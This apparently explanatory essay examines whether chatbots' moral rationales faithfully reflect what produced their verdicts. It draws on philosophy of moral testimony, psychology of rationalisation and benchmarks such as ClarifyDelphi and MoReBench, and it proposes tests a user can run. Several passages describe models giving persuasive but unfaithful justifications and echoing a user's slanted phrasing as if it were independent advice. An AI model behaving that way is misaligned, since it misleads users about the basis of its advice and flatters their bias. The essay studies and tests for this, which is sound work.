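Of 1,000 verdicts from the first chatbot, 700 would be sound and 300 unsound. It would give convincing rationales for 665 of the sound verdicts and 270 of the unsound ones, so 71% of the verdicts with convincing rationales (665 of 935) would be sound. That is barely above the 70% for all its verdicts, so the employee would learn almost nothing about whether a verdict was sound from reading a convincing rationale. The second chatbot would give convincing rationales for 630 sound verdicts and 90 unsound ones, so 87.5% of the verdicts with convincing rationales (630 of 720) would be sound.

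How much she learns from a rationale depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is about 1.06 for the first chatbot and 3 for the second. The first chatbot is better at defending its sound verdicts, but its rationales are less informative because it defends its unsound verdicts almost as well as its sound ones. If preference training makes a model more eloquent in defending both sound and unsound verdicts, its rationales could become less informative even if its verdicts stay the same.

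The rates also depend on the reader. Fewer rationales for unsound verdicts will convince a careful reader who knows the subject. But in Aziz's small study of hate-speech decisions, when decisions came with an explanation, participants trusted wrong ones almost as much as correct ones, which is closer to the first column than to the second.

Faithfulness can reduce *b*. If a verdict depended on phrasing, a faithful rationale would have to say so, and few readers would be convinced. So even someone who cares only about the quality of the argument has a reason to want faithful rationales. But faithfulness helps only when readers can recognise a bad reason. If the model relied on a prejudice that the reader shares, she might find a faithful rationale convincing.

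### What "sound" means when people disagree

The calculation treats every verdict as either sound or unsound, but what "sound" means depends on one's view of morality. If there are moral facts, a sound verdict could be a correct one. The employee's 70% might then refer to something real, but neither she nor the developer could measure it directly because, as Babic and colleagues point out, we have no "moral microscope" for observing such facts.

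A verdict could also count as sound if a reasonable person could accept it. Verdicts such as Delphi's approval of genocide "if it creates jobs" would still be unsound, but "report him" and "don't report him" might both be sound. A convincing rationale could then reassure the employee that reporting is defensible without giving her a reason to prefer it to keeping quiet.

A sound verdict could instead be the one the employee would reach herself if she knew the facts and had thought carefully about her own values. This makes soundness easier for her to judge, since she already partly knows what she cares about. But the same verdict could then be sound for her and unsound for a colleague who puts more weight on loyalty, so a developer couldn't publish a single rate of sound verdicts for everyone.

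On any of these readings, a rationale is weak evidence if the system would have produced an equally good one for an unsound verdict.

### A record of being right

The employee could ignore the rationale and ask how often the chatbot gets such questions right. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) discusses a version of this idea from medicine called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a doctor can be justified in believing an AI's diagnosis because the process usually gives correct results, even if nobody can inspect how it works. She might establish that the process is reliable by comparing the AI's diagnoses with her own.

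Ferrario and Loi understand trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. On their account, explanations foster trust in an AI only if they justify believing that it is trustworthy and this belief leads people to monitor it less. They doubt that explanations do this for the person using the system. But explanations could increase the public's trust in a doctor and an AI as a pair. Patients may trust the pair more if they know that the doctor does not trust the AI completely.

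*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that explanation and trust require conflicting attitudes. A person has to question an explanation to benefit from it, whereas trusting a system means setting aside questions about its reliability. The paper suggests that different people could do the questioning and the trusting. For moral advice, independent testers could critically examine many rationales, and ordinary users could then rely on their findings.

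To measure how often a moral adviser is right, a person has to know the correct answers, and then she seems not to need an adviser. Howell thinks philosophers exaggerate this problem. Someone can test an adviser on questions she can judge and then rely on it for others. She can also accept other people's word that it is reliable, as most of us do with scientists. And we often believe a stranger's directions without any evidence that the stranger is reliable. If we had to establish the reliability of every source before believing it, we would always need another source, without end.

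These replies work less well for language models, because good performance on the tested questions may not carry over to untested ones. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes an experiment that hid the morally relevant features of a scenario among irrelevant details. Several models did significantly worse than people, and the now outdated Claude 3.7 Sonnet became much worse at picking out the relevant features. The usual test questions mention little besides those features, so they spare models the part of moral reasoning that involves finding them. The employee's own account of her colleague will probably include more irrelevant details than those questions do.

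A record also needs to be long. If she tested the chatbot on 50 questions she felt sure about and agreed with it every time, it could still be wrong on up to about 6% of similar questions, at the usual 95% confidence level. She would have learned even less about questions she is unsure of. *Recognition Without Authorization* cites an earlier study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found little agreement among models on everyday dilemmas. If each dilemma has only one correct answer, those models cannot all be reliable, even if each has a good record on easy cases.

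Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* offers some evidence from ordinary use. It argues that models decide well which of millions of users' requests to answer and which to deflect, and that this shows considerable ability at a certain kind of normative reasoning. But developers can say which requests they want a model to refuse and check whether it does, whereas they have no comparable list of correct answers about whether to report a colleague.

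Even a good record might not lead people to rely on the right systems, since participants in the study by Landes and colleagues followed an adviser about as much after receiving useless advice as after receiving useful advice.

### Judging for oneself

A decade before ChatGPT, Howell imagined an app called Google Morals that would answer moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions. Many people would feel uneasy about using it to decide whether to eat meat or push a man in front of a trolley, even if it were always right. Their unease must therefore have another source than doubt about the app's reliability.

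Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, restates an explanation she first gave in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Someone who takes a moral verdict on trust may gain knowledge but not moral understanding. Understanding why a moral claim *p* is true means grasping the reason *q* that makes it true. Hills describes this grasp as a set of abilities. In suitable circumstances, the person can:

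- follow someone else's explanation of why *p* is true
- explain it in her own words
- conclude that *p* when told that *q*
- reach the right conclusion about a similar case when told the relevant reason
- give the reason *q* when told that *p*
- give the right reason for the conclusion in a similar case

Hills thinks this understanding matters partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly. She also connects it with acting well. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives correct change only out of self-interest, and so deserves no moral credit for it. Hills considers another shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right. His motives may be good, but unlike a virtuous person, he hasn't acted on the reasons that make his action right.

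This debate is mostly about verdicts given without reasons, which Hills calls pure moral testimony, but a chatbot usually gives reasons too. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, observe that people seem less uneasy when someone accepts on another's word that an act is "wrong because unjust" than when they accept only that it is wrong. After reading the rationale, the employee could probably follow and repeat the explanation. One could test whether she had the other abilities by asking what she would think if the employer never gave salary advances.

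Someone who wants to understand why reporting is right does not need a faithful rationale. A sound argument that gives the reason can help her, even if that reason did not influence the model. A one-sided argument is less useful, because she also needs to see why the opposing considerations carry less weight.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that there is nothing especially wrong with relying on others for moral beliefs. People do it whenever they take moral advice. In one example, a couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the wealthier set of parents to contribute more to their wedding. They have a financial interest in the answer, so they may not trust their own judgement. In other cases, the adviser may be better at distinguishing racist jokes from merely tasteless ones, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

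Sliwa admits that relying on someone else's moral judgement looks bad in some cases. In one, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. Sliwa thinks this disturbs us because Sam doesn't already know the answer. In another case, Eleanor accepts on a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. The problem here may be that the question is so controversial that we can't expect to find a reliable adviser.

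Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that we have a duty, other things being equal, to reduce the risk of acting wrongly, and that this can require us to defer to someone who judges better. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a short reply to Hills, accepts that understanding is better than mere knowledge but points out that nobody gains understanding by ignoring a reliable adviser.

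Hills accepts that some people would do better to find a good adviser and do what they are told. She concludes that relying on moral testimony is usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable. The disagreement between the papers is therefore smaller than their titles suggest, and it concerns what a fully virtuous person would do rather than what the employee should do by Monday.

Even Sliwa's defence offers little support for trusting a chatbot, because it concerns advisers we have reason to think are reliable and better placed to judge. The couple ask a friend because she doesn't share their interest in the money. If the employee's phrasing shows that she already wants to report her colleague, a chatbot that follows that phrasing will repeat her bias back to her as if it were independent advice.

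### People rationalise too

If the reasons people give for their moral judgements are often unfaithful too, it may seem unfair to demand faithful ones from AI. Babic and colleagues make this point when they call the human mind "much like a black box". Psychologists have given it some support.

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Jonathan Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model, in which moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and people look for reasons afterwards. He compared the reasoning person to a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge seeking the truth. Reasons can still matter in his model, because one person's reasons can affect another's intuitions. He thought people could also reason their way to a judgement on their own, but rarely did.

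Haidt's best-known evidence came from a small, unpublished study with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy in 2000. They told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Many students said this was wrong because of the risk of birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded these harms, the students often dropped that reason but still said it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

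The experiment resembles the tests in which researchers delete a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes, and it has similar weaknesses. Royzman, Kim and Leeman argued in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that many participants didn't believe the story's assurances that nobody would be harmed. If so, the reason they gave may have been their real one, and the interviewer had not removed it.

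McHugh and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that agreeing with a reason doesn't prove that one's judgement rests on it. They checked whether participants mentioned harm unprompted and applied that reason consistently to other cases. Few did both, and some still admitted that they had no reason for their verdict. So dumbfounding probably occurs, though how often is less clear. People's responses to an unusual story designed to remove every ordinary reason may also be a poor guide to how they judge an expense claim.

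Even if Haidt is right, reasons that come after a judgement can still be accurate, but the person who gives them and her listeners may have no way to tell when they are.

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly for argument, so that people could persuade others and judge whether to be persuaded by them. This would explain why people look for reasons that support their own side and are often satisfied with weak ones, but are more critical of other people's reasons. When several people disagree and want the right answer, each can point out what the others have missed, and the group may reason better than its members would alone.

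If Mercier and Sperber are right, we shouldn't expect any single speaker, human or not, to give a balanced account. Hearing from people who disagree protects us against one-sided accounts. The employee doesn't get that protection from a chatbot that adopts the view implied by her question, because it gives her only arguments for the side she was already on.

### What we know about a human adviser

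We also judge a human adviser by whether she acts on the reasons she gives. If a friend tells the employee that honesty matters more than loyalty, the employee can remind her of this when she wants someone to cover for her. People may respect her less if she applies the principle only to others, so she has a reason to state principles she is willing to live by. A chatbot loses nothing if it argues for loyalty in the next conversation. Its developer can be held responsible for the system, but would rarely have to answer for one piece of advice about a colleague.

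However, accountability doesn't make people's explanations faithful. Someone who has to justify herself may become more careful, or just better at thinking of excuses. Babic and colleagues value justifications partly because even a false one gives others a claim to dispute. The employee can also dispute what the chatbot says, but winning the argument may change nothing beyond that conversation.

Shared experience helps people guess what an adviser has left out. The employee knows how friendship, envy or fear of losing a job can affect someone's judgement, because they affect hers. If her adviser dislikes the colleague, she can allow for it. She is unlikely to guess that a model's verdict might depend on how the options are labelled. Experience may also contribute to moral understanding, as Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*. A friend who has had to choose between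 a job and a sick child may notice things that someone who hasn't would miss.

But people with similar experiences can share prejudices, so an adviser from a different background may be more useful. The output of a model trained on text from many societies could sometimes include a consideration that nobody in the office would think of.

The employee may also have seen over many years whether her friend's advice was fair and whether the friend followed it herself. This is an advantage over a chatbot, although people do take moral advice from newspaper columnists and strangers whom they know only from a few paragraphs. But a biased columnist or friend influences fewer people than a model with the same bias, which can give slanted advice to millions.

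Researchers can ask a model the same question 50 times, then change one word and ask again, without the memory of earlier answers affecting later ones as it would with a person. They can therefore build up in days the kind of track record that takes years with someone they know, but they have to start again when the developer replaces the model.

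## Ways to make moral rationales checkable

Most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice will never run an experiment on it, but they can ask for answers that give them more to check. Developers can also build systems whose reasons are easier to compare with their verdicts. Some proposals help readers find what a rationale has left out, and others test whether the verdict depends on the reasons given.

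### Asking for the case on both sides

The employee can ask the chatbot for the strongest cases for reporting her colleague and for keeping quiet. She should ask before it gives a verdict, because a model that has already written "yes" may write a weak case for "no". Asking for each case in a separate conversation is safer still. She can then see whether the chatbot's original three sentences left out anything important, such as what would happen to the child if the father lost his job.

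In IBM's *The AI ethics illusion*, Nigel Melville of the University of Michigan suggests that AI can "enrich arguments and human understanding of all sides" of a moral decision if people use it well. This is an expert's opinion, not an experimental result. In the experiments by Krügel et al. and Landes et al., each participant received advice in only one direction, so the results don't show whether people would rely on two-sided advice more sensibly.

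Two good arguments may not help the employee decide which is better. The chatbot might also omit the best argument for one side. When only one option is defensible, as with gratuitous cruelty, asking for arguments on both sides can make the other option look respectable. If the chatbot then gives a verdict, the two arguments don't show what produced it.

### Naming the fact that would reverse the verdict

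The employee could also ask which change to the facts would reverse the chatbot's answer. Suppose it replies that it would advise her to keep quiet if her employer never gave salary advances. She can test this by describing the case again in a new conversation, with that fact added. In the old conversation, the chatbot could see its prediction and might stick to it.

The study by Matton and colleagues gives some reason to expect such predictions to be right. Models' explanations tended to cite the facts that most affected their answers, though less reliably on medical questions than on questions about social bias. But the models were explaining their answers rather than predicting new ones, and the questions were not moral dilemmas.

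A correct prediction can also tell her almost nothing. Suppose the chatbot says it would change its verdict if her colleague had not falsified the claim. She learns only that it does not recommend reporting innocent people. She should ask for a change that would alter the verdict but leave the deception in place.

The verdict might also flip for some other reason. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* notes that a model can give different judgements, with different reasons, when given the same dilemma twice. The employee therefore needs to repeat the original question several times and try changing a detail that shouldn't matter. Even then, she will have tested only the fact the chatbot named, and if it was going along with her phrasing, it is unlikely to have named that as a reason.

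### Clarifying questions

A chatbot may give poor advice because the user has left out an important fact. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that asks for such facts. The user enters a situation, and Delphi returns a first verdict. ClarifyDelphi then asks a question, and Delphi judges the situation again with the user's answer included. If the user offered someone a cup of coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" is a better question than "When did you offer it?", because it is fine to give coffee to a colleague but not to a toddler.

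The researchers first trained the system on questions written by people, who had imagined that a colleague was asking them for advice. They then used reinforcement learning to reward questions whose answers could change Delphi's verdict. For each question, another model made up one answer that should strengthen the usual judgement and one that should weaken it. Delphi gave probabilities for "bad", "ok" and "good" after each answer, and the reward was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

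reward = ½ KL(*P*₁ ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*P*₂ ‖ *M*)

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two sets of probabilities, *M* is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Matton and colleagues used to measure causal effects. The reward is 0 if Delphi's probabilities are the same after both answers.

Pyatkin and colleagues tested the questions on 500 situations. They asked people whether they could think of one answer that would support their own judgement of the situation and another that would reverse it. They also measured how often the made-up answers reversed Delphi's verdict.

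| How the system produced its questions | People could think of both kinds of answer | Answers that reversed Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 0.44 | 25% |
| Always asking "why" | 0.37 | 22% |
| Writing many questions and picking the one that most divided Delphi's verdicts | 0.35 | 33% |
| Training on human questions only | 0.34 | 21% |

People found ClarifyDelphi's questions the most useful, and asking "why" nearly as useful. The questions in the third row had the largest effect on Delphi's judgements, but people found them less useful. A fact can therefore change a model's verdict without seeming important to people, and a user would want to know when that happens.

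The user sees the verdict before and after each answer, so she can tell which answers changed it. But she gets no rationale to compare with the change, and the wording of her answer may have affected the verdict as well as its content. Pyatkin and colleagues stopped after three questions because the system got worse at combining the answers with the original situation. They say the model is for research, not for giving advice, and most of the people who supplied its training data lived in the United States.

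A question can also suggest its own answer. The researchers told question writers to avoid yes-or-no questions where possible, to prevent leading ones such as "Do you intend to give it to a kid?"

Today's chatbots can generate similar questions without a separate system, but researchers have rarely tested whether these chatbots can detect when they need more information. Only three of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey examined this. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) includes this ability in its test of moral competence.

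### Chatbots that question the user

A Socratic chatbot asks questions to help the user reach her own view. Matthias Uhl, one of the researchers behind the experiments on ChatGPT and the trolley problem, has tested this approach at the University of Hohenheim. Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *Studie Vertrauen & KI*, a university press release from May 2026, describes an experiment with Republicans and Democrats in the United States. Participants talked to a chatbot for a few minutes and then redistributed taxes, and they could favour members of their own party. Half used an ordinary chatbot, and half used one that applied the Socratic method to moral questions.

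People who had talked to the ordinary chatbot tended to favour their own party, while those who talked to the Socratic one mostly ignored party membership. The press release doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the difference. It also doesn't mention a comparison group without a chatbot, so the Socratic chatbot may have made people fairer, or the ordinary one may have made them less fair.

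A Stanford working paper, *Beyond argumentation*, reports two larger experiments with 5,000 participants in total. The Socratic chatbot asked people to state the arguments for their position on a political issue. In the first experiment, the chatbot moderated extreme positions on gun regulation more than writing down one's thoughts did, which suggests that the conversation had an effect beyond making people stop and think. It also moderated them more than an AI that helped people manage their emotions or one that corrected their grammar. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 400 people that tested a combination of staged exercises and personalised Socratic questions. It concludes that such a conversation can make people more ready to recognise that their beliefs may be wrong.

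Being more moderate or humble does not necessarily make people judge better. In 1850, many Americans considered the immediate abolition of slavery an extreme position, and a conversation that moderated an abolitionist's view would have made it worse.

With a Socratic chatbot, the employee examines her own reasons, which she is better able to check than the chatbot's. She can't blindly follow its verdict if it never gives one, but it can still steer her through its choice of questions. For example, "What will happen to his child if he is dismissed?" and "How would you feel if you were his employer?" push her in opposite directions. She can check for this by describing the case again as if she leaned the other way and seeing whether the questions change.

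### Computing the verdict from rules

Developers can also write the moral rules themselves and have a program apply them. Testers can then compare each verdict with what the rules imply. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, call this a top-down system. A bottom-up system learns its moral behaviour from data, and a hybrid combines the two. Vijayaraghavan and Badea favour hybrids because fixed rules are rigid, but they acknowledge that their recommendations rest on limited evidence.

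A very simple rule-based adviser for expense claims might use this rule:

report = deception AND honest alternative AND NOT serious danger to someone else

The adviser could give the values of these three conditions as its rationale, which would faithfully describe how it applied the rule. The employee could also work out for herself what answer the adviser would give if her employer never gave salary advances.

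However, someone has to decide whether a salary advance was a realistic alternative and whether the child was in serious danger. If a language model fills in these values from the employee's message, her phrasing could influence them and therefore the verdict, and the rule would not show this. Delphi's hybrid version had a similar weakness, because its graph showed how the system combined Delphi's verdicts but not where they came from. Vijayaraghavan and Badea also describe an "interpretation problem", in which any symbolic rule can be interpreted in endless ways.

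Writing enough rules is also very hard. Selmer Bringsjord, a computer scientist and cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, told IBM that machines would need formal versions of ethical theories, ethical codes and laws to reason morally. He added that he did not know of a precise formal version of even traffic laws.

### Deciding from the stated reasons alone

Another design still uses a language model to reach the verdict but limits what it sees. One model reads the employee's question and writes down the relevant reasons, and a second model gives a verdict from those reasons alone. The question's wording can therefore affect the verdict only through the reasons. In an ordinary chain of thought, the wording can also affect the verdict directly, because the model can still see the question when it decides.

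Yuan and colleagues' study of honesty suggests that this restriction would make a difference. The model that tried to predict deceptive recommendations from shortened deliberations did no better than guessing, so many of those recommendations would have been different if it had made the decisions.

But the first model could still select reasons that fit the employee's phrasing. If she asked "should I report him?", it might write only about the deception, and the second model would then output "yes". The verdict would depend on the stated reasons, but the reader would not learn why the first model gave those and not others. The first model could also include its verdict in the reasons, for example by writing that reporting is the only honest course.

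Developers could reduce both problems by giving the first model a neutral version of the question, asking it for reasons on each side and removing any sentence that states a conclusion. They would still need to test whether the neutral version kept any of the original's slant.

### Training models to reason in steps

A developer can instead train a model to follow a set method. In *MoralReason*, An and Du pair 680 ambiguous moral scenarios with examples of how someone would reason about each one under a particular moral framework. They train the reasoning itself with reinforcement learning, and aim for models to apply a framework consistently to scenarios outside the training data. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) evaluate 12 open models and teach structured moral reasoning through distillation, in which one model learns from another's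 output.

*Diverse Human Value Alignment for Large Language Models via Ethical Reasoning* proposes five steps: gather the facts, identify the relevant social norms, list the options, assess their effects from several ethical perspectives, and reflect on the result. This structure makes some omissions easier to see. If the list of options contains only "report him" and "keep quiet", the employee may notice that she could also talk to her colleague first.

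If she knows which framework a model is supposed to use, she can also check whether its verdicts fit that framework. A utilitarian adviser should become less likely to recommend reporting if she adds that the child would lose access to medicine. If it doesn't, either it isn't applying the framework or it is giving more weight to some other consequence, which should appear in its rationale.

This mainly checks consistency. A model could learn to write about duties in Kant's style and give verdicts that fit his theory without the written steps influencing those verdicts. The risk is greater when developers reward the reasoning text itself.

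### When faithful reasons are bad

Suppose a rule-based adviser has only one rule: always report a false expense claim, whatever the consequences for anyone else. It tells the employee to report her colleague and quotes the rule. If she adds that the child will die without the medicine, the verdict stays the same, as the rule implies. The rationale is completely faithful, but most people would reject the rule.

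Testing a model cannot settle whether a reason is good, because that depends on what matters in the case. If a developer made a system apply a bad rule without exception, its explanations could become more faithful while the system became more harmful. The employee can see the rule and argue against it, but she has to make the moral judgement herself.

### What evaluations measure

Users can check only a few answers, so they also depend on researchers' evaluations of the model. Few researchers have tested whether moral rationales are faithful. The survey by Snoswell and colleagues, which covers papers found up to July 2025, shows what researchers have tested instead. A paper can appear in more than one row of the table.

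| What the papers did | Papers, out of 69 | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 (75%) | Agreement with the reference |
| Asked for a justification | 33 (48%) | Nothing until someone assesses it |
| Compared verdicts across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 (41%) | Consistency |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 (39%) | Mostly plausibility |
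| Tested whether the justification was the real basis of the verdict | 0 | Faithfulness |

The fourth row counts mostly as plausibility because nearly all its papers relied on human judgements of the text, though some looked for specific errors such as contradictions. Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to combine work on moral reasoning with the faithfulness tests for chains of thought. They argue that a justification helps people cooperate only if the system would treat the same consideration as binding in similar cases. A consistency test can check part of this, but even a perfectly consistent model can produce inaccurate explanations of how it reached its judgements.

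*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a Google DeepMind proposal published in *Nature* in 2026, comes closer to examining what produces a verdict. Julia Haas and colleagues identify three difficulties. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. Moral decisions also depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral, and people around the world hold different moral views.

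They recommend both adversarial and confirmatory tests. For the expense claim, an adversarial test might describe an innocent mistake in words that usually accompany fraud, to expose imitation. A confirmatory test might check that the verdict changes when the deception is absent. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, the paper argues that moral competence is probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

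The proposal is a plan for future tests, so it does not show how competent current models are. It also targets moral competence, which differs slightly from faithfulness. A model is morally competent if morally relevant considerations produce its verdicts, even if its rationale describes them badly. A model that relied on something irrelevant could still be faithful if its rationale described this accurately. Testing either property requires changing the case and observing the verdict, but testing faithfulness also requires comparing the result with the rationale.

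*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, grades the reasoning itself. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios and 23,018 criteria, written by 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy. Each criterion describes something a good response should include or avoid, and has a weight from −3 (very harmful to the response) to +3 (essential). For the expense claim, one criterion might be that the response considers whether the child's need excuses the deception. An AI judge checks the model's deliberation against each criterion.

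This method allows for moral disagreement. The researchers asked experts to write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the scenarios, and the two sets had similar average scores (0.53 and 0.55). A fair test of reasoning should score good arguments similarly whichever side they take, but this also means that a high score is of little help in deciding which conclusion is right.

On average, the 14 models tested met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against one another. These averages come from the paper's table of results, and its text gives lower ones (77.5% and 41.5%). In several model families, the smallest model scored highest unless the researchers adjusted for length. The researchers suggest that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a low score could reflect brief written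 reasoning rather than a careless decision.

*MoReBench* measures something close to plausibility, but with detailed expert criteria instead of readers' general impressions. It doesn't measure faithfulness, because it never tests whether the deliberation produced the answer. For closed models such as GPT-5, the judge usually sees only a summary of the deliberation. The scores of models' deliberations correlated moderately with those of their final responses after adjusting for length (0.47, p = 0.08), and weakly without the adjustment (0.21). Even a strong correlation would show only that models that deliberate well also tend to write good answers.

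### Checking the expense claim

The employee can do a small faithfulness test herself. The chatbot's rationale was that her colleague could have asked openly for a salary advance, so she varies that fact. She describes the case in neutral terms and asks whether to report him or keep quiet, and why. She puts each version to the chatbot ten times, each time in a new conversation with any memory feature switched off. The table shows invented results for two chatbots.

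| Fact added to the case | Chatbot A says "report him" | Chatbot B says "report him" |
|---|---|---|
| The employer gives salary advances on request | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The employer gives advances, and the office recently moved to another floor | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| The employer never gives advances | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Suppose both chatbots' rationales for the first version say that the colleague could have asked for an advance. Chatbot A's verdict usually changes when he can no longer do so. If this fact made no difference, a gap as large as that between 9 and 3 would occur only about 2% of the time. The irrelevant detail about the office had no effect. If the new rationales say that he had no honest way to get the money, they fit the change, and she has good evidence that this part of the rationale is faithful.

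Chatbot B recommends reporting him either way. The salary advance may still have influenced the verdict, since the deception alone could have been enough to decide it. But if chatbot B had told her that its answer would change for an employer who never gave advances, it was wrong. She should also read its new rationales. If the chatbot now argues that he could have asked a charity for help, she has reason to suspect that it is finding an alternative to support a verdict it would have given anyway.

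She used a neutral question throughout, so neither result shows the effect of her original phrasing. To test that, she can keep the facts the same and ask "should I report him?" ten times and "should I keep quiet?" ten times. If the chatbot usually says "yes" to both and gives only the deception and the sick child as reasons, its explanation leaves out the wording that decided the verdict. If it passes this test as well, she still has to judge whether the lack of a salary advance should affect the verdict as much as it does for chatbot A.
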